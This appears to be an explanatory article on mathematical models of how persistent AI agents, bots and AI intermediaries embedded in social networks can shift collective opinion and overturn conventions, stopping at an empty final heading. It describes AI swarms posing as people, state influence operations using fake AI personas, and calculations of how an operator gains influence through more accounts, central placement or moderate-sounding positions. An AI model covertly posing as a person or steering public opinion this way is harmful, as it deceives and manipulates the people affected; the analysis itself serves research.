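# How AI agents embedded in social networks could shift collective beliefs

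## AI agents as members of a human network

People form many of their beliefs by watching what others around them say and do. Since the 1950s, researchers in psychology, statistics, economics and computer science have modeled this process mathematically. Their field is called opinion dynamics or, where the question has a right answer, social learning. Some of the people's neighbors in these networks are now AI agents, which are programs that post, reply or choose as members of a network. An AI agent may run on a language model or be a simpler bot. It can also be a persistent agent, which influences others but never changes its own position (also called a "stubborn agent", "zealot" or "inflexible agent"). A few persistent agents might steer a group to their position, split it, or keep it from agreeing, and the models help researchers work out when each happens.

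In these models, a social network consists of people and the links between them. A link from Ben to Ana means that Ana sees Ben's opinions. Links can run one way, as when a columnist reaches thousands of readers but sees almost none of their opinions. Each link to Ana has an influence weight, w, which is the share of her attention that goes to that source. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, treat the weights as a finite resource that each member divides among sources, including the member's own current opinion, so Ana's weights add up to 1. An AI agent is one more source, and any weight Ana gives it reduces the weight she gives to other people or to her own opinion.

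### Private belief, expressed opinion and convention

Most models track one number per person and call it an opinion, but that number can stand for different things. A private belief is what a person takes to be true. An expressed opinion is what the person says or posts. A convention is a choice that people make because others make it, with no fact that makes it right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives driving on the right in the United States as an example, and notes that philosophers also commonly cite money and language. The alternatives are in some sense equally good, and the pattern persists because it solves a coordination problem. According to O'Connor's *Convention for One Thought* (2026), this account goes back to the philosopher David Lewis in 1969 and is arguably still the received view.

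People often express opinions that differ from their private beliefs. In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that people will publicly deny a plain fact when everyone else in the room denies it. *An Influence Network Model to Study Discrepancies in Expressed and Private Opinions* (Ye, Qin and colleagues, 2018) cites a finding that over a third of jurors in criminal trials would have privately voted against their own jury's decision. In the paper's model, a person's expressed opinion is a weighted average of their private opinion and the average opinion their neighbours expressed a moment before. The weight on the private opinion is the person's resilience, φ, which ranges from 0 to 1. For example, someone with a private opinion of 0.8, a resilience of 0.6, and neighbours who express 0.3 on average will express 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. If AI accounts lower the neighbours' average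 to 0.1, the person will express 0.52, although their private opinion has not changed yet. It may change later, because in this model private opinions respond to what others express.

People's own attitudes may not change when their perception of what others think does. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, followed 1,063 people through five survey waves around the June 2015 ruling. After the ruling, people thought that others supported same-sex marriage more than before, but their own attitudes had not changed. In Tankard and Paluck's controlled experiment, however, the prospect of a favourable ruling changed both perceived support and personal attitudes.

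A convention can shift with even less change in belief. A whole group can switch to a new name for an object without anyone learning or unlearning a fact, and a committed minority above some critical mass may be enough to cause the switch. So an experiment in which AI agents overturn a naming convention does not establish that the same agents could change what people think about a vaccine, because there people have reasons and earlier commitments to weigh against the majority's opinion.

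### The averaging rule

The standard starting point is a rule that the psychologist John French published in 1956 for the case of equal weights and the statistician Morris DeGroot generalized in 1974. DeGroot wanted a simple way for a panel of experts to pool their probability estimates. Under the rule, each person's next opinion is the weighted average of the opinions they see now:

xᵢ(t + 1) = wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)

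Here xᵢ(t) is the opinion of person i in round t, and wᵢⱼ is the influence weight that person i gives to person j.

Proskurnikov and Tempo use a network of three people, here called Ana, Ben and Cleo. Ben sees the opinions of both Ana and Cleo, who see Ben's but not each other's. Each person divides attention equally among the opinions they see, including their own, so Ana and Cleo each give ½ to themselves and ½ to Ben, while Ben gives ⅓ to each of the three. Suppose they are estimating how likely a new bus line is to pay for itself. Ana starts at 0.9, and Ben and Cleo both start at 0.2.

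In the first round Ana moves to (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55 and Ben to (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3 = 0.433. Cleo sees only 0.2 and stays there. In the second round Ana's view reaches Cleo through Ben, and Cleo moves to (0.433 + 0.2)/2 = 0.317.

| Round | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.492 | 0.394 | 0.317 |
| 3 | 0.443 | 0.401 | 0.356 |
| 4 | 0.422 | 0.400 | 0.378 |
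| limit | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The gap between Ana and Cleo halves in every round after the first, and all three settle at 0.4. The plain average of the starting opinions is 0.433, so the group has not weighed its members equally. A member's share in the final opinion, which French called social power, is the sum of the weights that people give the member, each multiplied by that person's own social power. Ana's power is therefore ½ of her own plus ⅓ of Ben's, which makes it ⅔ of Ben's, and the same holds for Cleo. Since the three shares add up to 1, Ben has 3/7 and the other two have 2/7 each, and 2/7 × 0.9 + 3/7 × 0.2 + 2/7 × 0.2 = 0.4. Ben has the largest share because he sits between the other two, not because he knows more than they do. If Ben had started at 0.9 and Ana at 0.2, the group would have settled at 0.5.

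*Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) explains why opinions converge under this rule. Someone with the lowest opinion must be listening to someone with a higher one, and someone with the highest must be listening to someone with a lower one, so the distance between the extremes shrinks. The group is sure to reach consensus if a path of links leads from everyone to everyone and the group does not run in a perfect cycle. Two people who ignore their own opinions and copy each other, for example, form such a cycle and will swap positions forever.

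The rule makes people rather naïve. Ben's opinion in round 1 already includes Ana's, so when Ana averages it in, she counts her own view a second time as if it were new information. Golub and Jackson show that a large group of such people can still get the right answer. If everyone starts with an independent, unbiased guess, the group converges on the truth as it grows if and only if the social power of its most powerful member shrinks towards zero.

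The same rule can represent a persistent agent as a member who gives weight 1 to its own opinion. One such agent eventually brings the whole group to its position if its opinion can reach everybody and nobody else is persistent. Real people resist more than that. A common extension of the rule, by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, includes anchoring, which means that people keep some weight on their initial opinion at every update.

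### What can happen to the group

In a consensus, all members hold the same or nearly the same position. Persistent agents succeed completely when the group reaches consensus on *their* position, but a consensus on another position may still reflect their influence, as the 0.4 above reflects Ana's. Polarization is a wide spread of opinions and, in the strict case, two opposed camps. In a stall, a group that would otherwise agree keeps fluctuating or stays undecided. The agents may also have no lasting effect, so that the group ends up where it would have been without them. Observers can establish this only by comparing the group with a similar one that had no agents. This is one reason why, as DiResta (2026) notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, it remains an open question whether AI-assisted influence campaigns move public opinion.

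Researchers usually measure polarization by the variance of opinions, which is the average squared distance from the group's mean. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux et al., 2026) applies this measure to the opinions people express. If five people express opinions of 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.25)/5 = 0.20.

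| Five opinions | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.128 |
| 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

*How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics* (2021) points out that under the DeGroot rule, the variance falls to zero in a network where opinions converge. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, it drops from 0.109 to 0.0003 in four rounds. The variance has to be read alongside the average, because a group that agents have pulled to 0.9 has the same zero variance as one that met in the middle. An even spread and two camps can also have almost the same variance, as the rows with 0.125 and 0.128 show. Papers also use different scales. Gaubert and colleagues code opinions as −1, 0 or 1, which makes every variance four times what it would be on a scale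 from 0 to 1.

### Four ways an AI takes part

A hybrid group is one in which humans and AI agents interact as members, unlike Moltbook, the network of AI agents without human participants that *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) examines. An AI agent can be a disclosed member, which takes part openly as a machine, as Grok does when it replies to users on the platform X. Disclosure can also be partial. In the experiment of *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), all participants read in the consent form that AI agents may be in the discussion, whether or not any are, and afterwards answer a questionnaire about whether they think they met one.

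A covert persona is an AI agent that passes for a person. People in text chats have long used tone, timing and responsiveness to judge who they are talking to, but *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) argues that these cues no longer distinguish humans from machines. A false identity can also make a message seem more authoritative. In October 2026, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had disrupted two operations, one Russian and one Iranian, that used AI and spread their messages through fake journalists and a fake think tank.

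*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest definition of a malicious swarm, as a set of AI agents that keep persistent identities and memory, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need minimal human oversight, and can work across platforms. Older botnets posted the same text on a schedule, which made them easy to spot. Schroeder and colleagues estimate that a single adversary could run thousands of AI personas. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of New York Times reporting, describes the nearest real case so far, in which hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and coordinated their own posts with minimal human interaction. The campaigns were crude, but they meet at least the parts of the definition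 about coordination, oversight and multiple platforms.

An AI intermediary is a system that rewrites, explains or summarizes what people say to each other. It acts on the links between people, so it doesn't need an account or have to display an opinion. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) lists a LinkedIn feature that polished users' posts for more than two years before it was discontinued, video summaries on YouTube, and explanations of posts on X. In the paper's model, a system that leans one way acts on everyone like an "invisible neighbor" with a persistent opinion. An intermediary's opinion can also change over time. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds to the DeGroot rule an AI system that averages the population's beliefs and feeds the result back to everyone, so its output changes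 as their beliefs change.

### How an AI agent differs from a stubborn person

Models of how opinions spread included stubborn people long before language models existed, and the same equations apply whether the stubborn agent is a person or an AI. AI agents differ from stubborn people in how long they last, how many there can be, and how alike they are.

A program can hold a position indefinitely, whereas even a stubborn person sleeps, gets bored, loses an argument or leaves. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms to stay in a community around the clock and over long periods. But an AI agent's persistence depends on how it is set up. When Gaubert and colleagues filled networks with Grok agents, the agents revised their statements in response to their neighbours. The variance after eight rounds also depended on their instructions, averaging 0.36 when the agents had to write what the group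 would agree on and 0.57 when they had to give their own opinion.

An operator can easily run many copies of an AI agent, and their influence in a network adds up. Suppose someone divides their attention equally among ten friends, one of them stubborn. That friend has an influence weight of 0.1. If an operator gets five agents added to the list, each of the fifteen sources has a weight of about 0.067, and the operator's five have a combined weight of one third. To get the same share, the stubborn friend would have to recruit four other people and keep them all promoting the same view.

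Copies also share their habits, even when nobody coordinates them. Tsirtsis and colleagues had nine language models from five families improve human-written posts while preserving their meaning. The models tended to shift the posts in largely similar directions, for instance in favour of gun control and against atheism, perhaps because they learned from much the same internet text. Ten stubborn people will usually be stubborn about different things, so some of their errors cancel out, whereas ten agents that run on one model may all err the same way. Golub and Jackson's result does not rule this out, because it assumes that the members' starting errors are independent. A thousand copies could together carry a shared mistake into the final opinion even if each had a negligible share of social power.

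## How one agent that never changes its mind can move a whole group

Under the averaging rule, a lone persistent agent that reaches everyone, directly or through others, eventually brings the whole group to its opinion, even if each person gives it very little weight. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) studies groups made up entirely of language-model agents and concludes that a single stubborn agent can take over a network of agreeable ones. The mathematics is right, but it assumes that members keep no attachment to the opinions they started with. If they keep even a weak attachment, the agent no longer brings the group all the way to its opinion.

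### Why a small weight is enough

Take a group in which everyone starts with the same opinion, x. Each person gives weight w to an agent with the fixed position b, and the other 1 − w to members of the group, themselves included. After one round everyone's opinion is w·b + (1 − w)·x(t), so the gap between the agent and the group becomes

b − x(t + 1) = (1 − w)·(b − x(t))

At w = 0.05, each round closes 5% of the remaining gap, so the gap halves about every 13.5 rounds (0.95^13.5 ≈ 0.5) and is about a tenth of its original size after 45. At w = 0.2 it halves about every 3 rounds, and at w = 0.001 about every 693. The group ends at b in every case, but the weight sets how fast it gets there, and that can decide what happens in practice. If people update once a day, 693 rounds take almost two years, and the vote or the rumor may be long over by then.

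The result also holds when people start with different opinions, and when some of them never hear the agent themselves. Let the column y(t) hold the people's opinions, the matrix Q the weights they give each other, and the column r the weights they give the agent. The averaging rule is then y(t + 1) = Q·y(t) + r·b. Each person's weights add up to 1, so if e(t) is the column of gaps between b and the people's opinions, the terms in b cancel and leave

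e(t + 1) = Q·e(t), and therefore e(t) = Qᵗ·e(0)

*Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* (Boudourides, 2026) gives the condition for these gaps to shrink to zero: a path of links must lead from the agent to every person. If someone hears the agent directly, their row of Q sums to less than 1, because part of their attention goes to the agent. If someone is two links away, their row of Q² sums to less than 1, and so on. Once every row of some power Qᵏ sums to less than 1, every k further rounds multiply the largest gap by a factor below 1.

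The distance between a person's opinion and the agent's is the weighted average of the distances of everyone that person hears, with the agent's distance counted as zero. People who disagree with the agent can slow others' movement toward its opinion but can't stop it, because they are moving toward it too.

*Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012) explains this another way, by tracing an opinion back to its origin. You start with Ana and pick one of her sources at random, using the influence weights as probabilities. You then pick one of that source's sources in the same way, and continue until you reach a persistent agent. The chance of ending at a given persistent agent equals that agent's share in Ana's final opinion. If there is only one persistent agent, the search always ends there, so Ana's final opinion is the same as that agent's.

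Suppose that Cleo, from the earlier group of three, gives an agent's opinion a weight of 0.05 and splits the rest evenly between Ben and herself. Ana and Ben don't hear the agent directly, but all three still end at its position. They take longer to get there, with the gap between their opinions and the agent's halving about every 49 rounds. The agent has no effect on people it cannot reach, either directly or through others. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a survey of the field, calls members "oblivious" if they have no anchor and no path leads to them from anyone who has one.

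### What an anchor changes

In the model that Friedkin and Johnsen published in 1990, anchoring is the weight λ on a person's initial opinion, and the other 1 − λ goes to the average of what they hear now:

xᵢ(t + 1) = λᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ)·[wᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)]

With λ = 0 this is the averaging rule, and with λ = 1 it describes a persistent agent. Notation varies between papers. Proskurnikov and Tempo use λ for a person's openness, which is 1 minus the anchoring here. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) uses θ for anchoring and calls it stubbornness.

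If Λ is the diagonal matrix of the anchoring values and W is the matrix of influence weights, the opinions settle at x* = [I − (I − Λ)W]⁻¹·Λ·x(0). Proskurnikov and Tempo show that this is guaranteed if everyone either has an anchor or is influenced, directly or indirectly, by someone who has one. Each final opinion is a weighted average of the initial opinions, but the weights differ from person to person. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that such a group typically settles into stable disagreement rather than consensus.

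For the uniform group, in which everyone starts at x₀ and has the same λ and w, the equilibrium takes two lines. At rest, the next opinion equals the current one:

x = λ·x₀ + (1 − λ)·[w·b + (1 − w)·x]

Collecting the terms in x gives

x = [λ·x₀ + (1 − λ)·w·b] / [1 − (1 − λ)(1 − w)]

Suppose the group starts at 0, the agent is at 1 and w is 0.05. With λ = 0, the formula gives 0.05/0.05 = 1, which is the full capture described earlier. With λ = 0.05, it gives 0.0475/0.0975, or about 0.49. With λ = 0.3, it gives 0.035/0.335, or about 0.10.

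| Anchoring (λ) | w = 0.01 | w = 0.05 | w = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The famous one-agent result therefore holds only in the top row. Once people have anchors, the weight determines how far the group moves as well as how fast. In the final opinion, the ratio of the agent's share to the initial opinion's share is (1 − λ)·w to λ, so the agent moves the group more than halfway only if w is greater than λ/(1 − λ). At λ = 0.3, it would need about 43% of everyone's attention. Abedini and colleagues find the same threshold for large groups in which everyone hears everyone.

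An anchor of 0.05 is enough to halve the agent's effect because it acts in every round, just as the agent does. Proskurnikov and Tempo point out that a person with an anchor is equivalent to a person without one who also listens to a "virtual" stubborn agent, fixed at that person's initial opinion. The AI agent is therefore no longer the only persistent source of influence.

Anchors also make the group settle sooner. Each round multiplies the distance to the final opinion by (1 − λ)(1 − w), so at w = 0.05 the distance halves in about 7 rounds with λ = 0.05 and in less than 2 with λ = 0.3. The agent's effect should therefore show mostly within a few exchanges if people have strong anchors, but should keep growing for as long as the agent stays if they have none.

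Proskurnikov and Tempo illustrate the difference with a group of four whose opinions start at −1, −0.2, 0.6 and 1. The third member never moves and receives between 34% and 45% of the others' attention. Without anchors, all four end at 0.6. When the other three have anchors of 0.21 to 0.29, they end at about 0.17, 0.35 and 0.67, so the third member no longer brings the group to agreement. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) finds a similar contrast in simulated populations where opinions are pushed by a bias in how language models read each other's messages. Populations that only averaged opinions amplified the bias into a confident but wrong consensus, while populations with anchors stayed close to where they should have been.

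An agent that never changes its mind can win over people even as they grow more stubborn. In *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents Under Time-Varying Dynamics*, Hunter and Zaman (2018) model people who give less and less weight to each new post, as psychological studies suggest they do. The final opinions don't depend on how people harden, provided that they don't harden too fast. If someone hears only the agent and gives its posts the weights 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their initial opinion has a weight of just 1/100 after 99 posts, and it keeps shrinking toward zero. By then a new post barely moves them, but the earlier posts have already brought them close to the agent's position. If the weights are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the person hardens too fast, and the weight of their initial opinion never falls below 1/2.

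### Position and the number of accounts

Everyone in the uniform group hears the agent equally well, but on a real network an agent has particular followers, and its effect depends on who they are. When people have no anchors and give the agent little weight, the fraction of the gap that closes per round is roughly the sum, over all followers, of each follower's social power times the weight they give the agent. Ben has a social power of 3/7 and Cleo has 2/7, so an agent given a weight of 0.05 closes about 2.1% of the gap per round through Ben and 1.4% through Cleo. By this formula, if all followers give the same weight, one account with a single follower whose social power is 0.3 moves the group as fast as 300 accounts that each have one follower with a social power of 0.001.

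With anchors, the corresponding measure of a member's influence is the average weight of their initial opinion in everyone's final opinions. Proskurnikov and Tempo show that PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages, is the special case in which all anchors are equal. Google set λ to 0.15. Much as a page ranks highly if highly ranked pages link to it, an account is influential if influential people listen to it.

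Abedini and colleagues derive the effect of a persistent agent in three positions: the hub of a star-shaped network, where the others hear only the hub; a member of a group in which everyone hears everyone; and a leaf, at the end of one of the star's arms. The table applies their formulas with λ = 0.3, the agent at 1 and everyone else starting at 0. People who hear several sources divide their attention equally among them.

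| Agent's position | Others' average, group of 10 | Others' average, group of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Everyone hears everyone | 0.21 | 0.002 |
| Leaf | 0.10 | 0.001 |

An operator can partly make up for a poor position by adding accounts. Where everyone hears everyone, accounts that together received half of all attention would move the others to 0.54, which is still less than the hub moves them alone. The comparison favors the hub, because the hub of a star receives all the attention, while few people in real life have only one source. But it shows why an agent in a central position, such as an assistant that a whole team consults, may matter more than many accounts at the edge of the network.

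Hunter and Zaman applied their model to two Twitter networks, one of 104,755 users discussing Brexit and one of 40,456 discussing the French Gilets Jaunes protests. They added one persistent agent that posted no more often than the average user and calculated how the equilibrium would shift as particular users followed it. The average opinion rose fastest over the first 100 or so well-chosen followers. Choosing followers by their place in the network worked better than choosing the people who posted most or had the largest audiences. With 100 followers, the agent moved 1,197 people past the midpoint in the Brexit network and 403 in the Gilets Jaunes network.

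That is about twelve people per follower in the first case, but only 1.5% of the users who were open to change. The Brexit network also contained more than 20,000 users whom Hunter and Zaman classed as stubborn because their tweets were so one-sided, and when stubborn people hold different views, none of them can bring the whole group to their own. These figures are also predictions. Hunter and Zaman measured who followed whom and what people tweeted, but nobody added the agent and watched opinions change.

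Raw reach is often a fair guide to influence, but it can mislead badly about a single account. Boudourides found rank correlations between the two of 0.44 to 0.99 in eight networks under the Friedkin-Johnsen model. Among 475 members of the US Congress on Twitter, the account with the greatest direct reach ranked only 80th in modeled influence. *Detecting Bots and Assessing Their Impact in Social Networks* (2018) therefore measures the impact of a set of bots by the difference between the average opinion the model predicts with them and the average it predicts without them, rather than by the number of bots.

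### If people can become less open

The analysis so far treats λ as fixed, but people who sense that someone is trying to influence them may stop listening. *Steering Opinion through Dynamic Stackelberg Optimization* (Rastgoftar, 2025) models this as a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and anticipates the other's response. The stubborn agents choose how far to shift their stated positions, at a cost, and the regular members then choose how open to be. In the simulation, two stubborn agents start at −1 and 1 with 96 regular members spread between them, and the combined cost falls towards zero within 20 rounds.

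The model cannot show that people would defeat a hostile agent, because both sides in it want the same outcome, an average opinion of 0, and the stubborn agents must start on opposite sides of it. The order of moves does carry over to a hostile agent, and an operator who expects people to become less open to influence has a reason to sound moderate. Suppose people's anchoring grows with the square of the agent's distance from them, reaching 0.3 at a distance of 1. At w = 0.05, an agent at 1 then moves the group to 0.10, but an agent at 0.4 faces anchoring of only 0.048 and moves the group to 0.20, about twice as far.

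People who lower their openness listen less to each other as well as to the agent. In a group where everyone divides their attention in the same way, a share λ of any initial disagreement between two people remains at the end. Raising λ from 0.05 to 0.3 cuts the agent's effect at w = 0.05 from 0.49 to 0.10, but leaves 30% of each initial disagreement unresolved instead of 5%. Cutting only the weight on the agent, to 0.005, would reduce the effect slightly more, to 0.09, and wouldn't change how people listen to each other. But people would need to know which member is the agent.

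The outcome also depends on what people fall back on when they become less open to influence. In Rastgoftar's model, they fall back on their initial opinions, so even a group that reacts late can recover. In Hunter and Zaman's model, people who stop listening keep their current opinions, including any change the agent has already caused. People may also respond in the opposite way. Tsirtsis and colleagues examine the case where people hold their opinions less firmly the further those opinions are from their peers'.

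### Agents that are right, that drift, or that are human

The equations work the same way whether or not b is true. An agent that keeps repeating the correct dose of a medicine brings a group without anchors to its view just as surely as one that repeats a wrong dose. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018) describes models with "truth seekers", who give some weight to the true value at every update. Truth seekers who give it full weight move to the truth in the first round and stay there, which makes them stubborn agents by definition. Whether a persistent agent's influence is harmful therefore depends on what it repeats.

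Evidence from outside the group can limit the agent's influence. Chen, Farokhi and colleagues (2025), in *Using Gaussian Mixtures to Model Evolving Multi-Modal Beliefs Across Social Media*, model people who estimate a news outlet's political bias both from its articles and from each other. If people in the uniform group give fresh evidence a fixed weight in every round, the evidence replaces the initial opinion in the equilibrium formula. With a weight of 0.3 on evidence and w = 0.05, a wrong agent can hold the group only about a tenth of the way from the truth to its own position. But in Chen and colleagues' model, the evidence keeps a fixed weight only if social contact keeps adding some uncertainty. Otherwise people grow ever more certain, each new article counts for less, and an agent with a constant weight would eventually bring the group to its own position.

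An agent that drifts slowly is not strictly persistent, but it can come close. Suppose it moves a fraction d of the way towards the group in every round, while people without anchors move a fraction w of the way towards it. By the time they meet, the group has covered w/(w + d) of the original gap. With w = 0.05 and d = 0.001, that is 98% of the distance, and if both are 0.05, they meet in the middle. So the useful test is whether the agent moves much more slowly than the people around it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* describes a realistic example in which an AI model slowly follows its users' past values and so pulls them back towards what they used to think. If an agent instead drifts independently of the group, it takes the group along. When w = 0.05 and the agent moves by 0.001 per round, the group follows only 0.02 behind.

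The same equations describe a human campaigner, so any rule against persistence itself would also apply to someone who has spent thirty years campaigning for a safer road. Programs can keep going longer than people can, which matters more when group members have anchors. Without anchors, a campaigner who gives up after 27 rounds at w = 0.05 has already moved the group three quarters of the way, and it stays there. With anchors of 0.3, the group moves back towards its initial opinion once the campaigner leaves, and half of the effect disappears within two rounds. An agent has to stay indefinitely to keep such a group even a tenth of the way towards its position.

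## How large a committed minority must be to overturn a convention

Under the averaging rule, every persistent agent has some effect, and halving their number only makes the group move more slowly, or less far if people have anchors. Conventions have a threshold, called the critical mass, because people gain by making the same choice as others. A committed minority below the critical mass converts hardly anyone, while one slightly above it can convert everyone. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) calculated a critical mass of about 10%. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) found one near 25% in groups of people. Neither figure holds in every setting, and neither can be used to work out how many accounts it would take to change what people believe.

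### Why matching creates a threshold

Suppose a group uses the name B for some object, and a committed minority always says A. Wyse and Foxall (2024), in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, ask how often an ordinary member will say A when a share r of the names they hear are A.

If people repeat the last name they heard, there is no threshold, as with averaging. Ordinary members convert each other to A as often as to B, so these changes cancel out and only the committed minority shifts the balance, toward A. Even a 1% minority eventually wins, and the number of B users halves for every 69 or so names each person hears.

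People who gain by matching others do better to say whichever name they have heard more often. If they remember the last three names they heard, and each was A with probability r, the chance that A is in the majority is 3r² − 2r³. They will therefore say a rare name less often than they hear it, and a common name more often. Someone who hears A 10% of the time will say it only 2.8% of the time, while someone who hears it 90% of the time will say it 97.2% of the time.

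With a committed fraction p, the group comes to rest when the share of A that people hear equals the share that they and the minority say:

r = p + (1 − p)(3r² − 2r³)

The critical mass is exactly one ninth of the population, or about 11.1%. When the committed minority is 10% of the population (p = 0.10), the share of people saying A (r) rises from 10% to one sixth and stops. Only 7.4% of ordinary members then say A (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.074 = 0.167), because those who switch to A keep hearing mostly B and switch back. At p = 0.12, the equation has no solution below r = 1, so A spreads until everyone says it.

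### The naming game

The naming game models how people settle on a name with nobody in charge. In the two-option version that Xie and colleagues use, each person holds A, B or both. At each step, a random speaker says a name to a random listener, and a speaker who holds both picks one at random. If the listener already holds that name, both people keep only that name. If not, the listener adds it. Committed members hold A and never change.

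Suppose Ben holds only B, hears A from a committed member, and now holds both. He will keep only the one he next agrees on with someone. When 5% of the group is committed to A and nearly everyone else uses B, he is about 19 times as likely to return to B as to switch to A.

Let n_A, n_B and n_AB be the fractions of the group that are uncommitted and hold only A, only B or both. In a large group where anyone can meet anyone, they change as follows:

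dn_A/dt = −n_A·n_B + n_AB² + n_AB·n_A + (3/2)·p·n_AB

dn_B/dt = −n_A·n_B + n_AB² + n_AB·n_B − p·n_B

Everyone else holds both names, so n_AB = 1 − p − n_A − n_B. The terms come from the possible meetings:

- When an A user meets a B user, the listener ends up holding both names, which gives −n_A·n_B in each line.
- Two people who both hold A and B always agree, on either name with equal chance, which gives n_AB².
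- Meetings between people who hold both names and people who hold one produce, on balance, more users of that one name. This gives n_AB·n_A and n_AB·n_B.
- Committed members add A to the lists of B users, which gives −p·n_B. They also turn people who hold both names into A users, always when they speak and half the time when they listen, hence the 3/2.

When 5% of the group is committed to A (p = 0.05), a group that starts on B settles with about 89% of its members holding only B, 6% holding both and less than 1% converted to A. The group can settle with a B majority like this only up to p = 0.0979. As p passes that value, the share holding only B drops from 65% to zero.

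The critical value also determines how long the minority waits to win. In a finite group the minority always wins eventually, because a lucky run of meetings can tip the group. Xie and colleagues find that below the critical value, the average wait grows exponentially with the size of the group, so doubling the group roughly squares the wait. Above it, the wait grows only with the logarithm of the group's size, so a million people take about twice as long as a thousand. On a large platform, a minority just short of the critical value might need only a few more accounts to win quickly, whereas one far short of it might never win in practice.

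### The experiment with 194 people

Centola and colleagues recruited 194 people online and placed them in 10 groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs, saw the same picture of a face and typed a name for it. According to the *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), a match earned each player $0.10 and a mismatch cost each $0.10, though nobody's total could fall below zero. Players then saw the name their partner had typed, but not who the partner was. They did not know the group's size and earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed.

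Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers' confederates all began typing a different one and continued until the game ended. The researchers picked the new name from those that had often won in earlier games, such as "Mary", so that it would be about as attractive as the old one. The confederates never had to argue for the new name, so a very simple program could do their job. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (Ye and Zino, 2024) describes them as computer bots.

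The committed minorities made up between 15% and 35% of their groups. The ten groups formed five pairs, with a minority below 25% in one group of each pair and a minority of 25% or more in the other. In the five groups below 25%, where the largest minority was 21%, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name by the final round. In the other five groups, 72% to 100% of the other members used the new name where the minority was 25% to 27%, and all of them did where it was 31%. In one pair, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the minority that failed.

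This is good evidence that tipping points exist in human groups, but weaker evidence that the threshold is 25%. No group had a minority between 21% and 25%. The games lasted about 45 rounds on average. In the model that Centola and colleagues fitted to the games, the critical mass in such short games can lie between 20% and 30%. They do not expect 25% to be a universal value.

### Why the figures differ

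Most of the gap between 10% and 25% comes from how each model assumes people choose. In the naming game, a B user who hears A once then says A half the time. In Centola and colleagues' model, players say whichever name they have heard more often in their last M exchanges, because that earns the most. Someone who has heard A in four of the last twelve exchanges will say B every time. Centola and colleagues estimated M at about 12 from the players' choices, about 80% of which the model predicted correctly. At M = 12, the model's critical mass is 24.2%.

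| Names people remember | Critical mass |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | none |
| 3 or 4 | 11% |
| 12 | 24% |
| 25 | 31% |
| 100 | about 40% |
| no limit | 50% |

Payoffs matter about as much as memory. Centola and colleagues calculate that if the new name pays twice as much as the old one, a committed minority of less than 10% can overturn the convention. A preference for the old name raises the critical mass. For people who remember 12 names, Wyse and Foxall's method gives a critical mass of about 29% if they favor the old name just enough to break ties, and about 43% if the old name pays twice as much as the new one.

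Group size and network structure matter much less in this model. The threshold stays at 24.2% as the group grows from 1,000 members to 100,000. It looks less regular in small groups only because a minority must be a whole number of people. In a group of 20, the next possible minority above 20% is 25%. If each of 1,000 members meets only 10 others, the threshold falls slightly but stays above 20%.

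Small changes to the naming game also shift its 10% threshold. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) shows that the threshold drops to about 7% when only the listener updates. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) gives a range of 10% to 40% when people differ in how strongly they are committed. In populations of only language-model agents, the threshold ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the model, according to *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024).

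### When very small minorities win

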